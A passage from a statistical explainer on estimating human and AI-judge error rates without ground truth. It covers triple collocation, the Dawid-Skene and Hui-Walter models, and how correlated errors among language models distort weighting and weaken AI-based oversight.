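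The method relies on successive weeks being related, so it can't split the total for a batch of unrelated answers. It also assumes that errors are independent from week to week, which would fail if the human raters gradually became stricter. Tandeo and colleagues trace the idea to work by Mehra in 1970 and consider it promising, but they report no test in an operational forecasting system. Using more lags can help up to a point. In one experiment on Lorenz-96, a simple model of atmospheric behaviour, the estimates were best with four lags and worsened with more.

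Likelihood methods look for the variances that make the observed innovations most probable. They are flexible but have the same basic problem. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of a single gap between two scores depends only on the total variance, so every split of the total of 5 is equally likely. Tandeo and colleagues cite Todling for the general point that innovations from the current time alone cannot separate model error from observation error. *A lag‐1 smoother approach to system‐error estimation* (Todling, 2014) therefore adds the results of a smoother that uses observations from six hours later.

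Other likelihood methods use a long run of observations at once. The expectation–maximisation algorithm starts with guesses for the variances and uses them to reconstruct the whole history. It then estimates new variances from how far the observations and the model's one-step predictions differ from the reconstruction, allowing for the reconstruction's own uncertainty. Repeating these steps never makes the observations less probable, but the algorithm can settle on a local optimum. A Bayesian version starts with a range of plausible variances and narrows it as data arrive, though in practice it can handle only a few unknowns.

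Tandeo and colleagues warn that all the methods they review assume the model's errors are independent of the observations' errors, which is often false. For example, some satellite products use a model's output to turn raw readings into measurements. The same problem arises when a human rater sees the AI's verdict before giving a score.

### Adding a third source

With a third source, a developer can split the total error among the sources without relying on a pattern in space or time. Physicists have long used this method, which they call the "three-cornered hat". In 1998 Stoffelen independently developed a similar method, triple collocation, to compare winds from a weather model, buoys and a satellite. Triple collocation can also correct for sources that use different scales.

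Suppose a second AI judge, B, scores the same answers as the human and the first AI judge, A. The error variances are 4 for the human, 1 for A and 2 for B, and all the errors are independent. The developer doesn't know these variances but can measure the variance of the difference between each pair of judges' scores.

| Pair | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|
| Human and A | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Human and B | 4 + 2 = 6 |
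| A and B | 1 + 2 = 3 |

To find the human's variance, add the two differences that involve the human, subtract the one that doesn't, and halve the result:

- human: (5 + 6 − 3) / 2 = 4
- A: (5 + 3 − 6) / 2 = 1
- B: (6 + 3 − 5) / 2 = 2

*Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization* (Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues, 2012) uses an equivalent formula. It multiplies the difference between the human and A by the difference between the human and B, and averages the products over all the answers. The human's error is the only one that appears in both differences, so the average is the human's error variance.

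The formula assumes that each source's errors average zero, that their variance is the same for every item, and that no two sources share errors. A developer can subtract a constant offset between two sources, but a bias shared by all sources doesn't appear in the differences between them.

The precision of the estimates also depends on the number of answers. Zwieback and colleagues find that when the three variances are similar, 100 samples give an estimate with a typical error of 22%, and 500 samples are needed for 10%. According to their more general formula, the estimate is least precise for the best source. In the example, 500 answers give a typical error of about 8% of the human's variance but 18% of A's, and the developer would need 1,600 answers to get A's down to 10%. The larger error for A is a problem because A has the largest weight.

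*Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (Vural, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) used triple collocation in a working system that estimates soil moisture in Austria. The three sources were a satellite product based on radar, another based on microwaves emitted by the ground, and a computer model of the land surface. The researchers chose these because independently obtained data are less likely to share errors. The estimated errors varied by location and were much larger in mountains, as they expected from the known limits of satellite radar.

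Compared with the standard error settings, the local estimates had a neutral to slightly positive effect on forecasts of temperature and humidity. When Vural and colleagues compared the soil moisture with a separate estimate based on rainfall and evaporation, the results were worse in places where the method had assigned small errors to the satellite. A shared error could produce that pattern, but so could flaws in the comparison data.

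The combined score can serve as the third source only if the developer has already combined the human's and the judge's scores with the right weights. With those weights, the formula returns 4 for the human and 1 for the judge, but with equal weights it returns 2.5 for both. The Desroziers diagnostics give the same results. *How far can the statistical error estimation problem be closed* (Vogel and Ménard, 2023) cites a proof by Todling and colleagues that using the analysis in this way works only if the analysis is already optimal.

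### When two of the three share errors

Two AI judges that learned from similar data may well make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B still have error variances of 1 and 2, but their errors now have a covariance of 0.8. The variance of the difference between their scores falls from 3 to 1 + 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4. The variances of the other two differences don't change.

| Rater | True error variance | Estimate |
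|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | (5 + 6 − 1.4) / 2 = 4.8 |
| A | 1 | (5 + 1.4 − 6) / 2 = 0.2 |
| B | 2 | (6 + 1.4 − 5) / 2 = 1.2 |

The method subtracts the covariance from each AI judge's estimated error variance and adds it to the human's. In effect, it counts the AI judges' agreement as evidence of accuracy and attributes their disagreement with the human to noise in the human's judgments.

Inverse-variance weighting with these estimates gives the human a weight of 0.03, A 0.83 and B 0.14, and implies that the combined score has an error variance of 0.17. Its actual error variance is 0.91, barely better than A alone. The best weights, which account for the covariance, give the human about 0.20 and reduce the error variance to 0.78. The developer therefore almost ignores the human's judgment and believes the combined score is more than five times as precise as it is.

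Zwieback and colleagues simulated a similar case. One sensor had an error variance of 1, and the other two each had an error variance of 3, with an error covariance of 1 between them. The method estimated an error variance of 2 for all three, so the best sensor looked no better than the others. When the researchers put the known covariance into the formula, they recovered the correct values.

If the covariance between A and B were above 1, the estimate for A would be negative and the developer would know something was wrong, but at 0.8 the estimates look normal. Three independent raters with variances of 4.8, 0.2 and 1.2 would produce the same differences, so collecting more scores would make the developer more certain of the wrong numbers. Zwieback and colleagues give an extreme example in which five perfect sensors always agree with one another, and so do five sensors with identical errors.

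### How many assumptions are needed

Vogel and Ménard count the measurements and unknowns for any number of sources, I. The sources form I(I − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one measurement, the variance of the difference between its two sources. The unknowns are one error variance for each source and one error covariance for each pair, or I(I + 1)/2 in total. There are always I more unknowns than measurements, so the developer must assume values for I of the unknowns.

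| Sources | Measurable | Unknown | Assumptions needed | Covariances that can be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 21 | 28 | 7 | 14 |

With two sources, the developer needs one more assumption even after assuming that the sources are independent. With three, the developer has to assume values for all three error covariances, usually zero. With four or more, the developer can estimate some of the covariances but still has to assume the others. As sources are added, the number of assumptions grows, but the number of covariances that the developer can estimate grows faster. Multiplying different pairs of differences together, as Zwieback and colleagues do, only rearranges this information.

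Vogel and Ménard show that the pairs whose covariances the developer assumes must include a closed ring with an odd number of sources, such as the human with A, A with B, and B with the human. Each additional source then needs an assumed covariance with one source already in the scheme. A ring of four can't determine the variances, because they cancel out when the equations are combined. The assumed covariances can be nonzero but must be correct.

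For this reason, Vogel and Ménard advise building the ring from the sources whose errors are least likely to be related. They criticise the common practice of averaging the estimates from every group of three, which treats all independence assumptions as equally believable. They also note that errors in the assumptions can partly cancel, so a longer chain of comparisons isn't necessarily less accurate than a short one.

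### One human and several AI judges

These rules suggest a problem for a panel of one human and several AI models, though this is an inference from Vogel and Ménard's count, which they derived for geophysical data. Suppose the developer assumes that the human's errors are independent of every model's, but not that the models' errors are independent of each other. Every assumed pair then connects the human to a model, so the pairs never form a ring. The developer also has too few assumptions. With two models, there are two and the developer needs three. Adding models doesn't remove the shortfall, because each new model provides one more assumption but also raises the number needed by one.

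The missing number is the size of the error that all the models share. If the developer adds any amount to the human's variance and subtracts it from every model's variance and every covariance between models, the variances of the differences stay the same. The following sets of values all produce difference variances of 5, 6 and 1.4.

| Human's variance | A's variance | B's variance | Covariance of A and B | Best weight for the human |
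|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.40 |

The developer therefore can't determine from the scores alone whether the human should have a weight of 3% or 40%. Triple collocation produces the top row, which is the least favourable of the three to the human.

The developer is missing only one number, so one reliable number from elsewhere is enough to work out the rest. If the developer knows that the human's variance is 4, then A's is 5 − 4 = 1, B's is 6 − 4 = 2, and the covariance is (1 + 2 − 1.4) / 2 = 0.8. The developer could estimate the human's variance by carefully checking a sample of answers, or by asking a second person of similar skill to score the same answers. If the two people's errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and half of that is the human's variance.

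Asking the same person to score the answers again a month later is a poorer substitute. Any mistake the person makes both times cancels out, so they look more accurate than they are.

Two people can also share mistakes. If their errors have a covariance of 1, the variance of the difference between them is 6 instead of 8. The developer concludes that the human's variance is 3 and gets the bottom row of the table, which gives the human too much weight. A panel of two people and two models has six measurable differences, and the bottom row fits all of them, so the developer can't detect the mistake from the scores. The developer has to judge, using information other than the scores, whether the two people are less likely to share errors than the two models are.

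## Estimating the accuracy of raters from their votes alone

The methods described so far compare numerical scores, but many labels are categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", which can't be subtracted from one another. A developer can instead count how often the raters agree. With three raters, those counts can be enough to work out how accurate each one is. The reasoning is similar to that of triple collocation and can go wrong in the same way.

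### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose raters X, Y and Z label a large set of statements as accurate or inaccurate. Half of the statements are accurate, and each rater is equally reliable on both kinds. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If X and Y have accuracies x and y and their errors are independent, then

agreement of X and Y = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

The equation becomes simpler if we measure how far each rater is above chance. Define a rater's edge as twice the accuracy minus one, so that a rater who guesses has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater has an edge of 1. Then

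2 × agreement − 1 = (edge of X) × (edge of Y)

The developer can measure the left-hand side for each pair.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 74% | 0.48 |
| X and Z | 66% | 0.32 |
| Y and Z | 62% | 0.24 |

To find X's edge, multiply the two products that involve X and divide by the one that doesn't. The edges of Y and Z cancel, which leaves the square of X's edge:

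- X: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9
- Y: 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36, so the edge is 0.6 and the accuracy is 0.8
- Z: 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.16, so the edge is 0.4 and the accuracy is 0.7

Each square also has a negative root. With edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, the raters would have accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but would agree just as often as with the positive edges, because raters who all reverse their votes still agree on the same statements. The developer therefore has to assume that the raters are more accurate than chance. Assuming this for one rater is enough here, because all three products are positive, so the edges must have the same sign.

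The estimates are sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. With only 100 statements, each rate has a typical error of about five percentage points. If the developer measured 60% agreement between Y and Z instead of 62%, X's estimated accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 0.94.

### Raters with different kinds of errors

Real raters are rarely equally reliable on both kinds of items. A cautious rater might catch nearly all unsafe answers but also flag many safe ones. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) presented a model that allows for this. They developed it for patient records, where doctors' observations contain errors and the true answer may be unavailable.

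In the model, every item has a hidden true class, and every rater has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true class. The cautious rater's matrix might look like this.

| True class | Answers "safe" | Answers "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true class is fixed, one rater's error gives no information about another's. The developer can therefore calculate the probability of any combination of votes, given the true class, by multiplying the raters' individual probabilities.

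If the developer knew the true classes, filling in the matrices would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class for each item. The expectation–maximisation algorithm, which forecasters use to estimate variances, alternates between these two calculations:

1. Guess the class of each item, for example from the majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to calculate each rater's confusion matrix and the share of items in each class.
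3. Use those numbers to calculate the probability of each class for each item.
4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities, so that an item with a 70% chance of being unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe item and 0.3 of a safe one. Continue until the numbers stop changing.

The method starts by comparing the votes of raters X, Y and Z with the majority vote. X matches the majority on 89% of the statements, Y on 85% and Z on 77%. This overrates Y and Z, because their own votes helped to form the majority. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", then corrects the estimates gradually. After one more round they are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and with further rounds they approach the correct values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

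### Why three raters are the minimum

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review by Walter and Irwig (1988), compares the number of unknowns with the number of frequencies that the votes supply. For yes-or-no questions, each rater has an unknown false-positive rate and an unknown false-negative rate. The prevalence, which is the share of items whose true answer is yes, is also unknown. R raters can produce 2^R combinations of votes. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to one, so 2^R − 1 of them are free to vary.

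| Raters | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three raters supply just enough information to estimate their accuracy, but not enough to check the assumptions as well. Using more categories doesn't lower the minimum number of raters, and it adds many unknowns. Dawid and Skene studied five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which gives 60 unknown error rates and three unknown class shares. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates will probably be unstable unless the sample is very large.

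In their example, three radiologists checked X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. Taking the majority verdict as the truth gave lower miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, because the majority verdict leaves out any case that most of the radiologists missed. The model's estimates of the miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition.

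The second radiologist had the highest error rates of both kinds. Walter and Irwig point out that the same votes could arise if the first and third radiologists shared errors. With three raters, the votes are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Two tests in two populations

A developer with only two raters can estimate their accuracy by using two groups of items. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this for medical tests when no perfect test exists. Each population gives three free frequencies, so two populations give six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population.

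They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These error rates were close to those found earlier by the researchers who collected the sanatorium data. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. Some of the same patients may be in both sets of data.

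As with three raters, there is a mirror-image solution in which the sick and the healthy are swapped. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test has practical value, meaning its two error rates add up to less than one. Prevalence must also differ between the two populations, or the second adds nothing.

In principle, a developer could do the same with one human and one AI judge, using ordinary conversations and conversations in which testers tried to provoke unsafe answers. But the judge would need the same error rates on both sets, which is doubtful because the testers' conversations may well be harder to judge. The human's errors would also have to be independent of the judge's, which is more plausible than for two AI judges but far from certain.

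### What votes reveal when errors may be shared

Suppose Y and Z are language models trained on similar data, and shared mistakes raise their agreement from 62% to 70% without changing any rater's accuracy. The formulas now estimate accuracy at 81% for X, 89% for Y and 76% for Z, so X appears less accurate than Y even though it is still right 90% of the time.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without further assumptions, a developer can learn nothing about prevalence from the votes when the models' errors may depend on each other in any way. Suppose 57% of the votes are "toxic". A developer who thinks 10% of the items are toxic can explain the votes by supposing that the models vote the same way on toxic and harmless items, and so can a developer who thinks 90% are toxic. Adding models or prompts doesn't help, because this explanation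 fits every possible pattern of votes. Chen and colleagues also prove that any procedure that always reports an interval, and whose interval contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time in all such cases, must report the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

The explanation requires the models to be useless, which is hard to believe of modern ones. Assuming that toxic items attract at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless items do doesn't rule it out, because the numbers could still be equal, so the result doesn't change. Requiring strictly more votes would barely help, because the difference could be tiny. If the errors were independent, however, any accuracy above chance would be enough in principle to identify the accuracies.

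What does help is a minimum accuracy established outside the votes, for example on a sample with trusted labels. Suppose the developer knows that a model flags at least a share a of toxic items and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. If w is the share of all items that it flags, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ w / a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, w is 0.568 and the true prevalence is 65%. With a and b both equal to 0.7, the prevalence must lie between 38% and 81%. If it were higher than 81%, the model would have flagged more items than it did. If it were lower than 38%, the model could not have flagged so many, even if it had caught every toxic item. Weaker guarantees of 0.6 widen the range to 28–95%.

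The simulation used five answers per item, and the number of "toxic" votes on each item narrows the range further. The prevalence could be as low as 38% only if every toxic item received five "toxic" votes out of five, but just 21% of the items did. Chen and colleagues use these vote counts to reduce the range to 48–78%, without assuming that the errors are independent.

They also applied the method to 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled for toxicity. Experts had judged the same responses, calling 65% of them toxic, so the researchers could measure each model's accuracy and check the method's range against it.

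| Model | Responses flagged | Toxic responses caught | Harmless responses cleared | Range for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 80% | 87% | 50–71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 66% | 85% | 39–73% |
| Claude-2 | 27% | 35% | 86% | 16–79% |

All three ranges contain the true value. The other two models don't narrow the range from GPT-4. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracies widens that range to 47–74%. If the developer had kept only the number of votes for each response and not which model cast them, the range would have been 35–73% even before allowing for sampling error. For another 28,194 responses, only these counts were available, and the range was 55–100%.

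Chen and colleagues report how often each combination of these votes occurred, which is enough to fit the Dawid and Skene model, though they don't fit it themselves. Fitting it gives a prevalence of 51% instead of 65%, and implies that GPT-4 caught 97% of the toxic responses instead of 80%. A majority vote gives a prevalence of 48%. The model reproduces the frequencies of all eight combinations exactly, so a developer without the experts' labels would have no warning that it was wrong. Walter and Irwig had described this danger for doctors with similar training, who tend to misclassify the same patients.

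### Allowing for features of each item

A range of 50–71% may be too wide to be useful, and calculating it requires outside information about accuracy. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) try to recover a single estimate from the labels alone. They assume that at least three sources make independent errors among items that share the same true class and certain observed features, such as length, language or difficulty.

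Suppose, for example, that three raters are each right on 95% of short texts and 65% of long ones, with independent errors within each group. Half of the texts are short, so the raters' overall accuracy is 80%. Each pair agrees on 90.5% of the short texts and 54.5% of the long ones, or 72.5% of all texts. Applying the earlier formula to the overall agreement rate gives an accuracy of 83.5%, which is too high because the raters tend to make their mistakes on the same long texts. Applying it to each group separately gives the correct figures of 95% and 65%.

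Egami and Shin let accuracy vary with many features at once, including embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The aim is usually to study how the label relates to something else, such as whether officials conceal complaints about corruption, so their method doesn't need to settle the class of each item. It replaces each vote with a corrected value:

corrected vote = (vote − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

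Here a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. For a rater who says yes to 90% of the true cases and 10% of the others, a yes becomes 1.125 and a no becomes −0.125. These values average exactly 1 over the true cases and 0 over the others. With three raters whose corrected votes are A, B and C, the method then uses

AB + AC + BC − 2ABC

This combination protects against small errors in the estimated rates. If A and B average 1 on true cases, as they should, the result also averages 1 even when C is slightly off.

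In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, the researchers generated labels whose errors met the assumption. They then estimated how the tone of advertisements differed between Facebook and television. When they treated the majority vote of the three best labellers as the truth, their 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 1.8% of the time. Their method's intervals contained it 94.8% of the time. Even with 15 labellers, the majority vote's intervals contained it 54% of the time.

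The more demanding test used real labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4 for 1,412 online complaints in China. The researchers estimated how accusing prefecture officials of wrongdoing affected the chance that a complaint was reported to higher authorities. Expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. Labels from a single model gave between −1.87 and −0.39, depending on the model, and the new method gave −0.84. In repeated resampling, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert-based value 86% of the time, compared with 15–57% for the single models. A method that corrected the AI labels with 500 expert labels reached 98%. The new method was a large improvement on any one model, but its intervals were still too narrow, possibly because two of the three models came from OpenAI and may have shared errors that the observed features did not explain.

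### Testing for independence

Four raters give 15 free frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves six frequencies for checking the assumption. Egami and Shin propose fitting the model and testing whether it reproduces the frequency of every vote combination. They also propose repeating the analysis with different sets of three raters. If the assumption holds, the results should differ only by chance.

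A failed test is a useful warning, but Egami and Shin stress that passing doesn't prove independence. Suppose four AI models all reproduce the same misconception and otherwise make independent mistakes. Their votes fit the statistical model perfectly if the hidden class is the answer someone with the misconception would give. The test passes, but the method has measured how closely each AI model's answers match the misconception, not how often they are right.

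A developer can make the assumption more believable by choosing raters that are likely to fail in different ways. Egami and Shin suggest using different families of models, varying the prompts, and including people who haven't seen the other labels. Errors can be correlated within a group of raters as long as at least three groups have errors that are independent of each other. A panel of one human and ten related models has only two such groups, which is also why the developer couldn't find the human's error variance.

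### Repeated samples from one model

Asking the same model again is the cheapest way to get more votes, but its answers may not be independent given the true class. A judge that misunderstands an item may get it wrong every time. If the answers were independent, a developer could treat them as votes from separate raters with the same confusion matrix, and would need only three answers per item to identify the error rates.

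In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models and 250 items. Each model judged whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct, ten times under each of three prompts. Human labels served as the ground truth. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, even among items with the same true class.

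The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. For N samples with correlation ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. The following figures are for three of the models with the standard prompt. Zhang and Martinez measured the correlations at ten samples and used the formula for the other columns.

| Model | Correlation | 3 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | Limit |
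|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Ignoring this correlation badly distorts the estimated error rates. If the samples were independent, a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers would usually give a correct answer seven to nine yes votes out of ten, but real judges tend to give ten or none. Under a model that assumes independence, this unanimity makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, the model's 95% intervals never contained the true rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 0.31.

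Zhang and Martinez instead use a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability of a yes vote. That probability is drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The distribution for correct answers has a higher average than the one for wrong answers, and a single correlation parameter sets how widely the probabilities spread around both averages. When the correlation is high, most items have probabilities near 0 or 1, which matches how real judges vote.

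Three samples per item are enough if the developer already knows the correlation, but estimating it generally takes five. With four, two very different sets of values can produce the same votes. In one example, the votes are consistent with half of the answers being correct and the judge accepting 15% of the wrong ones, but also with only a quarter being correct and the judge accepting 38% of the wrong ones.

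The beta-binomial model can estimate prevalence from one model's repeated votes because it allows only one kind of dependence between errors. Chen and colleagues show that these votes can't determine prevalence when errors may depend on each other in any way. The assumed shape of the curves supplies the information that the votes lack, so the estimates are only as accurate as that assumption.

On the balanced part of the benchmark, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true false-acceptance rate 90% of the time. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they often gave the developer little information about the rate. The model's estimates were also poor in simulations when the correlation was very high. With a correlation of 0.9 and ten samples per item, it underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by 0.19. A majority vote of the ten samples was right on 86.5% of the items,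 the same as a single sample.

Zhang and Martinez also asked the judges to rate each item's difficulty, the kind of feature Egami and Shin recommend including. Accounting for these ratings removed less than 15% of the excess variation for four of the six judges they could compare, and at most 35% for any of them. Other features might do better, and different models may share less of their error than repeated samples of one model do. Still, a judge's difficulty ratings seem to be a poor guide to where it will repeat a mistake.

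Repeated samples from a judge also can't show whether it beats chance. When the researchers withheld the reference answers, all seven judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones on the harder part of the benchmark. The beta-binomial model assumes that judges accept correct answers more often, so its solution swapped the "correct" and "wrong" labels and tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

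## Errors that AI judges share with each other and with people

Repeated answers from one model share most of their errors. Different models also make many of the same mistakes as each other and as people. Shared errors change how much weight each source should get, and a rater who would improve the combined score if errors were independent can make it worse when errors are shared.

### The best weights when errors are correlated

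In the running example, the human's error variance h is 4 and the judge's, j, is 1. The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are best if the errors are independent. If the errors have a covariance of c, the variance of the combined score gains a third term:

variance of the combined score = w²h + (1 − w)²j + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the slope to zero, as before, gives the human's best weight:

w = (j − c) / (h + j − 2c)

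The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two typical errors. That product is 2 × 1 = 2 here, so a correlation of 0.5 means a covariance of 1. The top of the fraction is then zero, so the human should get no weight.

| Error correlation | Human's best weight | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance with a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
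| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 1.38 |

The AI judge alone has an error variance of 1. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the human's, and a developer still weights the two scores as if their errors were independent, the combined score has an error variance of 1.12. With those weights, adding the human's score makes the result worse once the correlation exceeds about 0.31. At 0.41, a correlation that researchers have measured between people's errors and a model's, the best weight for the human's score would be only 0.05.

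In general, the noisier rater should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the two raters' errors is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger, which is 1/2 here. Two equally good raters should always get equal weights, however similar their errors are. Correlation therefore affects the weights most when one rater is much better than the other.

The negative weight makes sense because, at a correlation of 0.75, the human's error tends to be 1.5 times the judge's, plus some noise. If the judge gives a score of 8 and the human gives a 6, the most likely explanation is that both scores are too low, the human's more so. The best estimate is therefore 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.5, which is higher than either score.

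Acting on such an estimate is risky. If the developer believes the correlation is 0.9 when it is 0.5, the weight of −0.57 gives a combined score of 9.1, and the developer expects an error variance of 0.54. The actual variance is 1.98, almost twice that of the judge alone. The developer can't detect the mistake from the two sets of scores, because they determine only the denominator, h + j − 2c, which is the variance of the gap between them. A high correlation also makes the denominator small, so a slight error in c changes the weight a great deal. Replacing a negative weight with zero is safer, and at a correlation of 0.75 it raises the error variance only from 0.88 to 1.

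### When the correlation is unknown

Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks often don't know how correlated the errors are. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection for this problem. It multiplies one source's precision by a number s between 0 and 1 and the other's by 1 − s, then combines the sources as if their errors were independent.

Setting s = 0.5 halves the human's precision from 0.25 to 0.125 and the judge's from 1 to 0.5. The weights stay at 0.2 and 0.8, but the calculated error variance rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The actual variance can't exceed 1.44, even if the errors are perfectly correlated. As long as the variances of 4 and 1 are right, the method doesn't overstate the result's precision at any correlation.

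The developer then chooses the s that gives the lowest stated variance. For a single score, this always puts all the weight on the better source, so covariance intersection returns the judge's 8 with a variance of 1 and ignores the human. This is the best available guarantee, because any weight on the human would do worse than the judge alone if the errors had a correlation of 1. But if the errors are independent, the developer gives up a reduction in variance from 1 to 0.8. The method is more useful when the sources rate several qualities at once and each is better at different ones, since the result can draw on both.

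### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used answers from two public leaderboards.

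| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract unrelated test-takers too. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

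On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

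Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy:

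similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On questions with five options, two such models with 80% accuracy would both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on another 1%, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

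The researchers then had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 other models' written answers to difficult exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral judge.

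More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. If the trend continues, better judges will be less useful as checks on each other.

Differences between models can also help in training. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels and often ends up outperforming it. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger model gained most where its mistakes differed most from the smaller model's. However, much of that relationship came from differences in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain from −0.85 to −0.35.

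### The effective number of votes

The formula for the effective number of votes works for panels of different models as well as for repeated samples from one, and it follows from the variance of an average. Suppose k judges each have an error variance of v, and every pair has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

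variance of the average = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

An average of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In effect, a part of each judge's error, with a variance of rv, is common to the whole panel, and averaging never removes it.

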